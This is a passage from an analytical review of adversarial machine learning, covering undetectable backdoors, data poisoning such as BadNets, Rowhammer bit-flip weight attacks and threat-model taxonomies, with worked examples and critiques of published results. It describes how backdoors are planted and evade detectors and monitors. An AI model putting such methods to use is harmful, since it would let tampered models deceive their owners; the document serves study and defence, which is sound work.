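The white-box results cover far fewer models. The main one concerns Random Fourier Features, a method that draws the first layer of a network at random and trains only the last layer. Its proof assumes that at least one of two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is too hard for efficient quantum algorithms. Goldwasser and colleagues also outline a similar result for networks with one random hidden layer of the common ReLU type. That result assumes that Sparse PCA is hard, where Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether random-looking data vary slightly more along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Choudhary and colleagues mistakenly attribute the Random Fourier Features result to Sparse PCA as well.

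In the lattice-based attack, the attacker leaves the training data and algorithm unchanged and interferes only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. There is no altered training sample to measure with D_x, and no original model to compare against with D_w, because the attacker never alters a finished model. A client who could verify that the right algorithm ran on the right data would still have to verify where the random numbers came from.

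Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably can't meet their white-box standard, because existing defences find statistical traces of it. A poisoned dataset may therefore look normal to people while a program can detect the resulting model.

All these guarantees are relative to the training procedure Train. A backdoored model that is indistinguishable from the output of one procedure may be easy to distinguish from the output of another. This limits the white-box results in practice, since developers usually start from random weights and train all the layers. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept.

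### Reference models that nobody trained

Choudhary and colleagues wanted a white-box guarantee for the kind of image classifiers that people download. They couldn't adopt the earlier definition unchanged, because nobody knows the exact probability distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. Instead, they let the referee draw the benign model from any distribution of "functionally clean" models, which do the intended task and have no backdoor, but need not come from a training procedure.

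In the proof, each reference model is a benign trained model with random noise added to some of its weights. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus the hidden change. Telling the two apart amounts to solving Sparse PCA, so if Sparse PCA is hard in the relevant range, every efficient tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers become wider.

"Tends to zero" is a weaker requirement than "negligible". An advantage of 1/log n tends to zero but is not negligible, because it stays above 1/n for large n. The difference matters if a tester can examine many models from the same attacker. With an advantage of 0.01, a tester needs on the order of 10,000 models to distinguish the two kinds reliably. With a negligible advantage, the tester would need more models than any efficient tester could examine.

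The choice of reference models has a larger effect on what the theorem means. Suppose a website hosts 1,000 models, ten of which have this backdoor, and no honest developer adds such noise. A test that recognised the noise would flag only those ten. In the game, the same test would have no advantage, because it would flag every reference model too. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a test that works perfectly on the website.

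Choudhary and colleagues reply that a model's answers determine whether it has a backdoor. A detector that flags a noisy model without a backdoor has therefore made a mistake, even if nobody would normally produce such a model. This is a good argument against a detector meant to be right about every possible model, but a poor one against screening, where the false alarms that matter are those on models people upload. A website could also refuse models with unexplained noise, with little inconvenience to honest developers.

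It is an open question whether anyone can recognise the noise. The three detectors were tested only on backdoored models and noisy reference models. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the results also apply to the original models, because the noise barely changes the predictions. This may be true of detectors that use only the predictions, but a detector that uses the weights could react to the noise directly.

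The reference models also don't behave exactly like the originals. The paper says in several places that they give the same answer as the original on every input, but the lemma behind this covers only inputs on which the original model's chosen label outscores the others by a large enough margin. In the tests, the reference models agreed with the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs, which is close but would fail a strict requirement of identical answers. The trigger worked about as rarely on the reference models as on the originals, so there is no sign that the noise itself created a backdoor.

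### A theorem about large models and tests on small ones

The theorem applies in the limit as layers become ever wider, and it doesn't specify a sufficient width. The measurements suggest that the tested models were not wide enough to make detection hard. In one combination, the backdoored models averaged 85.2% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for the reference models. Across all nine combinations, the reference models stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the originals. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could identify many of the backdoored models with an ordinary accuracy test, but not in every combination, since some backdoored models lost only 0.2 points.

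Sparse PCA is hard only if the hidden change is weak enough relative to the noise. In the theorem, the ratio of their variances, σ²/τ², must grow more slowly than k√(log d / m), where k is the number of coordinates in the hidden direction and m is the number of altered groups of weights. For one type of classifier, d was 512, k was 22 and m was 10, so this expression is about 17. The published ratios work out to between about 9,200 and 25,600, far above this value.

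A condition about growth sets no limit for a single size, so these numbers don't contradict the theorem. But with these numbers, detection is easy for a tester who has the original weights, as the proof allows. The noise alone has an average squared length of 512τ² per group, while the hidden change adds at least 9,200τ². The backdoored weights' squared distance from the original weights is therefore about 19 times that of the reference weights, and a tester could tell them apart by calculating D_w. Three existing detectors performed poorly in the experiments, but that isn't evidence that detection is computationally hard at these sizes.

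### An implementation for Random Fourier Features

For four years, the white-box result for Random Fourier Features had no reference implementation. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built one with ordinary scientific software, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. At their main setting, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a benign one. The secret key reversed 86.9% of the predictions, while a random false key reversed 48.9%, about chance. After a change to one parameter, the real key reversed at least 99.8%.

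Six statistical tests, three on the models' weights and three on their outputs, found no significant difference between backdoored and benign models. Repeated tests of the weights and outputs at ten settings, with inputs of up to 128 numbers, also found no significant difference.

A test that finds no difference may be too weak to find one. To rule this out, Collins and colleagues ran the same tests on two separately made benign models, reasoning that a sensitive test should sometimes tell them apart, but none of the tests did. By that reasoning, the result suggests that the tests are weak, although the paper presents it as reassuring. A better check would use a model with a known flaw that the tests should find.

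Such a flaw existed, because a tester with the key can see the difference at once. The key specifies a direction, and the backdoored weights fall into narrow, evenly spaced bands along it. In one version of the implementation, a check along this direction found every sampled set of weights in its expected band. Undetectability depends entirely on how hard it is to find this direction without the key, and none of the six tests searched for it. Collins and colleagues state that they didn't test the hardness assumption, that the sizes they used may be too small for it to apply, and that they didn't try a tester who adapts to earlier results.

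They also point out that this backdoor can leave a trace outside the model, because the attacker activates it by adding the same fixed change to every input. If the owner keeps a log of inputs, the change may show up as a recurring pattern, much like the repeated sticker in the training set. White-box undetectability assumes a tester who has the model but no records of how the attacker used it.

### Choosing between the three definitions

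| Definition | What it guarantees if met | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The attacker changed no more than a stated amount | Whether anyone would notice the change |
| List of detectors | Those detectors, with those settings, rarely tell altered models from the stated reference models | Whether another detector would succeed |
| Indistinguishability | No efficient tester with the stated access can tell the two apart, if the hardness assumption is true and the models are large enough | Whether the reference models resemble those in use, and whether logs or other records reveal the attack |

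A distance between the original and the altered data or model is the right choice when the condition limits how much the attacker can change. If an attacker can flip only a few bits in a phone's memory, we can tell whether an attack is feasible by counting the bits it flips. A distance isn't a good definition of "hard to notice" unless someone has tested which distances people or programs notice.

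For most reported attacks, an author can verify only that the attack evades a list of detectors. Indistinguishability requires a proof, because experiments can refute it but not establish it. Requiring it of every attack would also exclude most known backdoors, including many that existing detectors miss. An author can still use the structure of the indistinguishability game by specifying the testers, what they may see, the reference models, and the largest advantage that still counts as stealthy. For a claim about downloaded models, the reference models should be ones that honest developers have published, and the testers should include a plain accuracy test.

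## How the conditions combine into adversarial examples, backdoors and weight attacks

Wu and colleagues' general formula contains one or more terms for each of the three conditions, and their equations 2 to 4 use different terms for different attack paradigms. D_x and D_w are the distances between inputs and between weights. C_A and I_A measure the adversarial model's answers to benign and adversarial samples, while C_B and I_B do the same for the benign model.

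| | Adversarial examples (equation 4) | Backdoor attacks (equation 2) | Weight attacks (equation 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | D_x + C_B + I_B | D_x + C_A + I_A | D_x + D_w + C_A + C_B + I_A |
| What the attacker receives | Benign samples and a finished model, its answers or a similar model | Training data, sometimes with control of the training | A finished benign model and usually some benign samples |
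| What the attacker produces | Altered inputs | Poisoned training data or a backdoored model, then inputs with the trigger | Altered weights, often with a matching trigger |
| Stage | Inference | Pre-training or training, then inference | Post-training or deployment, then inference |

Equation 2 doesn't contain w0 because a model poisoned during training may never have had a benign counterpart. It also omits D_w and C_B because both require a benign counterpart.

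Equation 4 doesn't contain wε because the attacker doesn't change the model's weights. It follows from equation 3 by setting wε equal to w0, which makes D_w zero, C_A equal to C_B and I_A equal to I_B. This leaves D_x, I_B and two copies of C_B, which the attacker can't influence. If the attacker instead changes the weights but not the input, D_x is zero and equation 3 describes a weight attack without a trigger.

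The detailed formulas in the January 2024 revision appear to contain two misprints. In the formula for adversarial examples, the distance between inputs appears as D_w. The formula for a universal perturbation, a single change meant to fool a model on many inputs, minimises the loss against the correct labels, which would make the model more accurate. The loss should use the attacker's label, yε.

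### One model with two names

Suppose an attacker changes the third weight in the running example from 0 to −5. All five test samples have x3 = 0, so their scores and predicted labels stay the same. If the attacker then sets x3 to 0.5 in the sample (1, 1, 0), the score falls from 2 to −0.5 and the predicted label changes to −1. The correct label is still +1 because x1 is 1.

| Term | Result |
|---|---|
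| D_x | One number changed, by 0.5 |
| D_w | One weight changed (L0 = 1), by 5 (L2 = 5) |
| C_A | The altered model labels all five benign samples correctly |
| C_B | The benign model also labels all five correctly |
| I_A | The altered model labels (1, 1, 0.5) as −1, which is wrong |
| I_B | The benign model labels (1, 1, 0.5) as +1, so there is no error |

The change to the model is as small as possible in L0, but not in L2. The original weights (1, 1, 0) have an L2 norm of about 1.41, and the norm of the change is more than three times that.

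The trigger lowers each score by 2.5, which flips the labels of (1, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0.1, 0) but not of (2, 1, 0), whose score is still positive at 0.5. Benign consistency also depends on x3 being zero in ordinary inputs. If many of them had x3 = 0.5, the altered model would mislabel some even without an attacker.

This model results from a weight attack if someone edited its weights after training, and from a backdoor attack if poisoned training produced them. The model file would be identical in both cases, so no test of the model could show which attack produced it. Wu and colleagues draw the same distinction, in which a weight attack manipulates w0, whereas a backdoor attack trains wε from scratch. They therefore classify one method as a weight attack even though its developers called it a "handcrafted backdoor".

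The survey's own examples don't always fit this criterion. In both the Trojaning attack and the layer-wise weight poisoning attack, the attacker retrains a finished benign model on poisoned data rather than training one from scratch. Yet the survey lists the first as a weight attack and the second as a backdoor attack.

An owner who wants to know how the attacker got in has to distinguish poisoned training data from weights changed after training. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* lists different checks for each, such as searching the training data for poisoned samples in the first case and comparing the deployed model with a stored fingerprint in the second. A fingerprint taken after poisoned training wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the weights haven't changed since.

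### The first adversarial examples for neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. For an image x with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a chosen label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would

minimise the L2 length of r, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

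The length of r is D_x. The constraint f(x + r) = l is adversarial inconsistency as a hard constraint, and the limits on pixel values define Z_x, the set of valid inputs. Finding the shortest r that meets both constraints is hard to do exactly, so the paper instead minimised a weighted sum of the length of r and the loss against l, trying different weights. That sum is equation 4 without C_B and the optional terms.

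In one experiment, a small network labeled all its MNIST training images correctly, so C_B held for every starting image. An average (root mean square) change of 0.058 per pixel, or about 15 steps on the 255-step scale, was enough to reduce its accuracy on those images to zero.

Small changes still fool much better defended models, including Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting CIFAR-10 classifier from 2024. According to Wu and colleagues, by January 2024 researchers rarely published new methods for attackers who can see a model's weights. Instead, they used existing methods to train more robust models or design backdoor triggers, for example.

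### BadNets and the two levels of data poisoning

The best-known early backdoor attack is *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They added a small bright pattern, the trigger, to a corner of some MNIST training images and changed the labels. When they targeted one digit at a time, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, which satisfies C_A by almost any standard. At most 0.09% of images with the trigger did not get the attacker's label. Of the three conditions, the attack met stealthiness least well, since anyone who looked at a poisoned training image could see both the trigger and the wrong label.

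Later attackers have tried to fix this. Wu and colleagues observe that defenders have studied visible, fixed triggers thoroughly, and they expect attackers to move to invisible triggers that differ from image to image.

*BadNets* also shows a difficulty with equation 2, which searches for the poisoned samples and the weights together. This is accurate if the attacker runs the training, as Gu and colleagues supposed. But someone who only supplies data can't choose the weights, because the owner's training algorithm computes them. The attacker's problem then has two levels:

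- Outer level: choose poisoned samples that make D_x + C_A + I_A small for the model with weights wε.
- Inner level: wε is whatever the owner's training produces from the benign and poisoned data.

The running example shows how the inner level limits the attacker. Suppose training keeps the first two weights at 1 and b at 0, and sets only the third weight, w3. It minimises the sum of the squared differences between scores and labels, plus a penalty of 0.5 × w3² that discourages large weights. The five benign samples do not affect w3 because their x3 is zero. If the attacker adds k copies of (1, 1, 0.5) with the label −1, training sets w3 to −3k / (1 + 0.5k).

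| Poisoned copies | w3 after training | Score of (1, 1, 0.5) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | −4.29 | −0.14 | −1 |
| 10 | −5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Training on ten copies produces exactly the model that the attacker could have made by editing one weight, but the attack fails with only one copy. No number of copies can push w3 below −6, whereas someone editing the weights could set it to any value.

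Whether the attack works also depends on how the owner trains the model. If the penalty were 5 × w3² instead, the same ten copies would give w3 = −2 and the attack would fail. A claim that a poisoned dataset creates a backdoor is therefore incomplete without the training procedure, or range of procedures, for which it is true.

Many attackers add a trigger, change the labels and rely on ordinary training to teach the model to connect the two, rather than solving the two-level problem. Others use a surrogate, which is their own stand-in for the owner's model. Wu and colleagues describe one such method, the sleeper agent attack, which optimises small changes to the training data so that any model trained on that data should respond to the trigger.

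An attacker can create a backdoor without altering any training sample. In the batch ordering attack, which the survey also describes, the attacker changes only the order in which the algorithm processes the data. D_x is zero for the training set and every label is correct. The resulting model doesn't fit the survey's definition of an adversarial model, because nobody altered a finished model or trained on adversarial data. A model with Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor, in which the attacker tampers only with random numbers, doesn't fit the definition either. A broader definition would call a model adversarial if an attacker interfered with any part of its production.

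### Weight attacks on real hardware

Wu and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that they knew of no successful weight attack on an intelligent system in a real scenario. They thought the main reason was that changing chosen bits in memory is difficult and often takes special equipment or knowledge of computer architecture.

Most of the hardware results since then rely on Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. If a program repeatedly accesses certain rows, it can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, even when those rows belong to another program.

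*TBT* (2019) was an early proposal to plant a backdoor in a deployed model by flipping a few bits with Rowhammer. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a purely algorithmic attack. The attack required flipping 84 specific bits in one small network, and *TBT* assumed that an attacker could flip any bit they chose.

Two years later, Tol, Islam and colleagues reported what they called the first complete backdoor injection on actual hardware (*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, 2021). If "real scenario" means real hardware, the survey's remark was already out of date when it appeared.

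In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) attacked image classifiers on a desktop computer whose main processor and graphics unit share memory. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for three networks, each stored with either 8 or 32 bits per weight.

| Network | Bits per weight | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy before and after | Loss in points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 70 | 90.5%, 82.8% | 7.7 | 89.7% |
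| VGG-16 | 8 | 319 | 92.0%, 91.5% | 0.5 | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 1,513 | 90.9%, 87.3% | 3.6 | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 359 | 91.3%, 85.0% | 6.3 | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32 | 496 | 93.3%, 85.9% | 7.4 | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 32 | 1,701 | 96.1%, 85.1% | 11.0 | 88.7% |

Adversarial inconsistency is high in all six cases, but benign consistency varies. The 8-bit VGG-16 lost only half a percentage point of clean accuracy. The 32-bit ResNet-50's error rate rose from 3.9% to 14.9%, which an owner who knew the original accuracy would probably notice. Average clean accuracy fell by about six points, from about 92.4% to the 86.3% reported in the paper's summary.

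The attacks changed a tiny share of each model's bits. For the 32-bit ResNet-50, the 1,701 flipped bits were about two in every million. The changes were still easy to detect. Wang, Roy and Fei tested a defence that computes a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any bit changes, and compares it with a stored value before the model answers its first query. The defence detected the altered weights, taking between 2.4 and 206 milliseconds for the 8-bit models.

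However, an inspector who examined the file on disk would find no changes. Roy and colleagues point out that the flipped bits exist only in the copy in working memory, and that reloading the model restores the original weights. D_w is zero for the copy on disk and positive for the copy in memory, so a stealthiness condition for such an attack should specify which copy the inspector sees. Roy and colleagues didn't test whether monitoring the running model would reveal the attack.

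### Flipped bits that the attacker didn't choose

Other researchers have reduced the number of flips to one. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipping a single bit is enough to backdoor a full-precision model. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports the same for models stored with fewer bits per weight, with an average attack success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0%.

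These attacks seem to satisfy D_w, C_A and I_A almost perfectly, but Rowhammer often also flips other bits in the same region of memory, and which ones depends on the chip. Roy and colleagues tested the full-precision one-bit attack on memory chips from three manufacturers. With ResNet-20, it worked well on the first chip. On the second, clean accuracy fell from about 90% to 77.7% and attack success was 83.2%. On the third, clean accuracy fell to 64.2% and attack success was 66.7%. With VGG-16, clean accuracy fell from about 93% to between 52.5% and 75.2%.

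They also tested the method by Tol and colleagues on 8-bit models. With VGG-16 it preserved clean accuracy, at about 92%, but the attack succeeded only about 63% of the time. Their own method accounts for each chip's unwanted flips when choosing what to change. It succeeded about 90% of the time on all three chips, with clean accuracy above 83%.

Roy and colleagues had an interest in showing that competing methods were worse, and nobody else appears to have repeated the comparison. *BridgeHammer* isn't an independent check, because it constructs backdoors the same way as *ROBBIN* and shares three authors with it. Still, the problem Roy and colleagues describe follows from how Rowhammer works. A reported L0 distance of one bit covers only the change the attacker intended, while stealthiness and benign consistency depend on all the bits that actually flipped.

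The effect of flipping a single bit depends on which bit it is. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) induced bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor and used four of them on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips hit the highest bit of a weight's exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale. Such a flip multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655. With one of these flips, the models' average accuracy fell from 71.26% to 0.08%. The other two flips hit less important bits, and no model lost more than 0.08 percentage points of accuracy.

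The 0.08% figure is the worst result from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. An attacker shouldn't expect it from a single random flip, although average accuracy had fallen by a fifth after two attempts and by more than 99% after eight.

This attack has no trigger and makes the model useless for everyone. It fails equation 3 because C_A is very large, but it is clearly an attack on the model's weights. An author who wants to include such sabotage has to drop the benign consistency condition and say so.

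None of these results shows an attack on a system someone else was operating. Lin and colleagues worked in isolated environments with publicly available models and switched off the memory's error correction, which would have repaired single flipped bits. They found no flips on two other graphics processors. Their setting is plausible, since error correction is off by default on processors of this type and slows machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. But if "real scenario" means an attack on a working service outside the laboratory, these papers don't contradict the survey's remark.

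### A trigger that already works on the benign model

In the running example, the benign model answers (1, 1, 0.5) correctly, so the altered weight must have caused the error. The cause is less clear in the attack by Roy and colleagues. Its trigger is a 10 by 10 pixel patch that covers about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image and is optimised to push the model towards the attacker's label.

In a test of a defence, the model's weights were kept out of the parts of memory where bits can flip. ResNet-20's clean accuracy returned to 91%, but the attack still worked.

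| Bits per weight | Success with flipped bits | Success with the trigger alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 62% |
| 32 | 90% | 49% |

The paper confirms that the second column matches the trigger's effect on an unaltered model. The trigger is therefore a universal adversarial example for about half the images or more, and I_B is satisfied as well as I_A. Flipping the bits raised the success rate by 33 percentage points for the 8-bit model and 41 points for the 32-bit model.

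Equation 3 doesn't detect this overlap, because C_B tests the benign model only on the original input, not on the input with the trigger. Reports of such attacks should therefore give the success rate of the trigger alone as well as that of the whole attack.

### Attacks without triggers and attacks across paradigms

Some weight attacks use no trigger. Wu and colleagues describe two methods in which the attacker flips bits so that the model mislabels one or more chosen samples but labels other samples as before. Here xε equals x0, so C_A has to leave out the chosen samples, as in the earlier example of changing b.

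Backdoor attacks can also work without a trigger. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model on their own data and send in updates to its weights. The survey mentions an attack on such a system that teaches the model to mislabel rare but unaltered inputs. Whether an attack uses a trigger therefore doesn't distinguish backdoor attacks from weight attacks.

Federated learning also makes it harder to separate data poisoning from weight editing. In another attack, malicious participants train on data with a backdoor, then enlarge their updates so that these dominate the shared model. They tamper with both the data and the weights, but they never receive a finished benign model.

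Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) studied attackers who use Rowhammer during training to flip bits in the feature maps, the intermediate results that a network computes from its inputs. The network then learns the backdoor from the altered maps. This resembles a weight attack because it relies on memory faults, but the terms of equation 2 fit better because no benign weights exist yet. D_x is zero for the training data because the attacker doesn't alter them.

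Wu and colleagues argue that the three paradigms are difficult to combine into one attack because they occur at different stages. They also show that methods from one paradigm can be used in another. For example, universal perturbations can serve as backdoor triggers. The results in *ROBBIN* suggest that combining paradigms is easier than Wu and colleagues expected, since an optimised trigger and altered weights together did much better than the trigger alone.

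In another case from the survey, the attacker trains a large model that behaves normally, even when an input contains the trigger. The owner then compresses it to save memory, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits, and unwittingly creates a backdoor in the compressed model. A definition of this attack needs to apply benign consistency to both models, but adversarial inconsistency only to the compressed one. The large model must also label inputs with the trigger correctly, because otherwise a test before compression could reveal the backdoor.

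## Adding the attacker's goal, knowledge and access

Definition 1 describes what an attacker changes and how the model's predictions change as a result. A threat model adds what the attacker knows, which parts of the system they can access, how many attempts they have, and whether the owner can react. Two attacks can meet the same three conditions even though one requires a copy of the model's weights and the other requires only a public website.

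### One specification under three kinds of access

In the running example, suppose the attacker starts from (0.3, 0.1, 0), which the benign model correctly labels +1. The attacker wants the model to output −1, may change each number by at most 0.25, and must leave the correct label at +1. As shown earlier, the input (0.05, −0.15, 0) meets this specification, with a score of −0.1.

With full access, the attacker reads the weights (1, 1, 0) and calculates, without querying the model, that lowering x1 and x2 by 0.25 each is enough.

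With query access, the attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs but not the weights. If the outputs include scores, four queries are enough to recover the weights. The original input scores 0.4, and lowering each number in turn by 0.1 gives scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the first two weights must be 1 and the third 0.

If the attacker sees only labels, changing any single number within the budget reveals little, because the label is always +1. The attacker could instead try the eight combinations in which every number goes up or down by 0.25. Two of the eight produce −1, so the search takes at most seven queries. Trying every combination is impractical for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 2^3072 of them, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent search methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

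With no access, the attacker can train a substitute model, fool it, and hope that the same input also fools the target. The table shows two possible substitutes. Both label all five test samples correctly, as the target does.

| Substitute's weights | Input that fools the substitute | Substitute's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.05, −0.15, 0) | −0.025 | −0.1 |
| (1, −0.5, 0) | (0.05, 0.35, 0) | −0.125 | 0.4 |

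Only the first input transfers to the target. An attacker without query access to the target can't know in advance which substitute is better.

The successful input can be the same in all three cases, so the input alone doesn't show how much access the attacker had, but that access determines who could carry out the attack. An attacker with query access may submit hundreds of failed attempts first, and a log of 900 nearly identical stop signs looks suspicious even if the final photograph looks normal. A definition should specify whether the perturbation budget applies to every query or only to the final input.

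### What "white-box" and "black-box" include

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the settings used in training. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Gray-box attackers are in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights.

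Other sources define white-box and gray-box attacks differently. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies an attacker's knowledge of the model separately from their knowledge of the data. Someone who has downloaded a published model's weights but has never seen its training data is a white-box attacker in that scheme and a gray-box attacker in the NIST report.

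"Adaptive" also has two meanings. In the NIST report, an adaptive attack takes the system's defences into account. Duddu and colleagues assume that every attacker knows the defences, and call an attacker adaptive if they change their queries in response to earlier answers. An attacker who studies a defence and then submits a fixed list of inputs is adaptive only in the NIST report's sense.

The term "transfer attack" covers attacks with different levels of access to the target. Some attackers train the substitute model on the target's answers to their queries, while others never query the target before they submit the final input.

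Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. If a defence holds against someone who knows everything about the system, it should also hold against people who know less. But a successful white-box attack doesn't show that an outsider could do the same.

Evidence suggests that many real attackers use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sends low-confidence inputs to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change. This sample can't show how common sophisticated attacks are, because it leaves out any page that the detector misclassified with high confidence.

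### Who moves first

Gilmer and colleagues add the order of play to the threat model. If the attacker has to move first and chooses a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the method produces inputs from a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. If the defender has to move first, the attacker can tailor the method to the finished model. The defender must then withstand every method the rules allow, which is much harder.

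In the running example, suppose the owner discovers the attack with (0.05, −0.15, 0) and changes the weights from (1, 1, 0) to (1, −0.5, 0). The new model still labels all five test samples correctly, and it gives the attacker's input a score of 0.125 and the correct label, +1. The defence works if play ends here, but an attacker who gets another turn can submit (0.05, 0.35, 0), which is also within the budget. The new model gives this input a score of −0.125 and the wrong label.

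The order of moves wouldn't matter if the owner found the true rule, which has weights (1, 0, 0). In every test sample, x1 is at least 0.3 from zero, so no change of up to 0.25 could flip a label. Owners of real classifiers don't know the true rule, so anyone who claims that a defence works has to say who moved last.

Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented a wasteful research cycle. Several papers had proposed detecting adversarial examples by their statistical properties, which can work if the attacker moves before the defender. Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these detectors (ten, according to Vassilev and colleagues) by designing attacks against them.

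It also matters whether the defender can respond to attacks repeatedly. A company that retrains its spam filter every night can respond to the previous day's attacks, a strategy that Biggio, Fumera and Roli call reactive. A manufacturer that can't update a model after selling the device needs a proactive defence, designed for attacks that haven't happened yet.

### Two older schemes

Researchers were classifying attackers before they focused mainly on neural networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) trace the field to work on spam filters in the 2000s and reject the common belief that it began in 2014. Marco Barreno and colleagues developed an influential scheme in that period that sorts attacks along three axes.

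| Axis | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker influences training | Exploratory: the attacker only probes or exploits the trained model |
| Security violation | Integrity: harmful inputs get past the system | Availability: errors make the system unusable for legitimate users |
| Specificity | Targeted: the attacker cares about particular inputs | Indiscriminate: any input from a broad class will do |

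Gilmer and colleagues illustrate specificity with two spammers, one who has to get a particular message through the filter and another who is content to get any message through.

The axes are independent, so an attack can be causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. An example is poisoning a spam filter until it blocks most legitimate email. The scheme therefore covers attacks that fail Definition 1 because they don't preserve normal behaviour.

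"Targeted" here means that the attacker chooses the inputs, whereas in a targeted adversarial example the attacker chooses the label. Vassilev and colleagues use the word both ways. Their targeted evasion attacks aim for a chosen class, while their targeted poisoning attacks change the predictions for a few chosen samples.

Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli avoid this confusion by separating attack specificity (which inputs the attacker wants misclassified) from error specificity (which wrong label the attacker wants). Both are part of the attacker's goal, the first of three headings in their scheme. The second, knowledge, covers what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. The third, capability, covers whether the attacker can influence training and how they may change the data.

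Biggio and Roli's scheme puts the perturbation budget under capability, while Definition 1 puts it under stealthiness. An author should therefore say whether a budget is the largest change the attacker can make or the largest change people would overlook.

### The NIST taxonomy

The NIST report is the closest thing to a common standard. The current edition is from March 2025, and the OECD's AI Policy Navigator still listed it in May 2026. NIST has reported an error on the page where the index of attacks begins, so the main text is a safer reference.

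The report sorts attacks on predictive models, such as classifiers, by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The three goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. The table lists the six capabilities, with examples from earlier sections where possible.

| Capability | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker adds or changes training samples | The poisoned digits in *BadNets* |
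| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | Enlarged updates in federated learning |
| Testing data control | The attacker changes inputs after deployment | A sticker on a stop sign |
| Label limit | The attacker can't choose the labels of poisoned samples | Label-consistent poisoning |
| Source code control | The attacker changes the algorithm's code, including its random number generator | Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor |
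| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and receives predictions | A search for an adversarial example |

"Label limit" is a restriction on the attacker, not a capability. The entry for source code is more useful, because it covers an attack that Wu and colleagues' description of an adversarial model leaves out. Attacks on the weights of deployed models fit less well, because the report treats model poisoning as an attack on the training stage, while an attacker who uses Rowhammer can change a model's parameters after deployment.

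Classifying an attack requires knowing the attacker's goal as well as the method and the attacker's access, because the same method can serve different goals. Model poisoning, for example, appears under both availability and integrity, since someone who controls the weights can either ruin a model or make it err on a few chosen inputs.

### Seven sets and a test of their coverage

Duddu and colleagues propose a "streamlined threat model" made up of seven sets. An author describes an attacker by choosing values from each set. The table applies this model to the stop sign photograph, with a fixed budget and the target label "speed limit".

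| Set | Full access | Query access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Evasion | Evasion | Evasion |
| Role | Client | Client | Client |
| Capability | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Optimisation | Non-adaptive | Adaptive | Non-adaptive |
| Knowledge of the model | White-box | Black-box, labels only | Black-box, labels only |
| Interaction | Unlimited | A fixed number of queries | One query |
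| Knowledge of the data | No overlap with the training data | No overlap | No overlap |

The attacker without access still has one query because they have to submit the finished photograph. Attackers' roles range from the data's owner to the client who uses the finished service. A "malicious" attacker departs from the procedure their role prescribes, while an "honest-but-curious" one follows it but uses everything they see.

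The threat model describes who is attacking and with what means, but none of the seven sets includes the perturbation budget, the target label or the reference label. The three conditions are therefore still needed to determine what counts as success.

Duddu and colleagues tested the coverage of the seven sets by using them to describe the attackers in papers from leading security, machine learning and computer vision venues. The papers covered different kinds of model and setting, such as language models and federated learning. There were 95 papers on evasion, 53 on poisoning and backdoors, 29 on model extraction and 189 on four kinds of inference about the training data (70 on membership, 32 on attributes, 13 on distributions and 74 on data reconstruction).

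Duddu and colleagues say this survey is meant to "illustrate" that the threat model is comprehensive. It can do no more than that, because they searched for attack types already on their list and classified the attacks themselves. A harder test would look for attacks that the sets can't express. They name several that their framework leaves out, including hardware faults, changes to the order of training data, and inputs that slow a model down. Hardware faults account for most of the weight attacks that researchers have carried out on real machines. An author can add values to the sets, but the counts don't show how well this would work.

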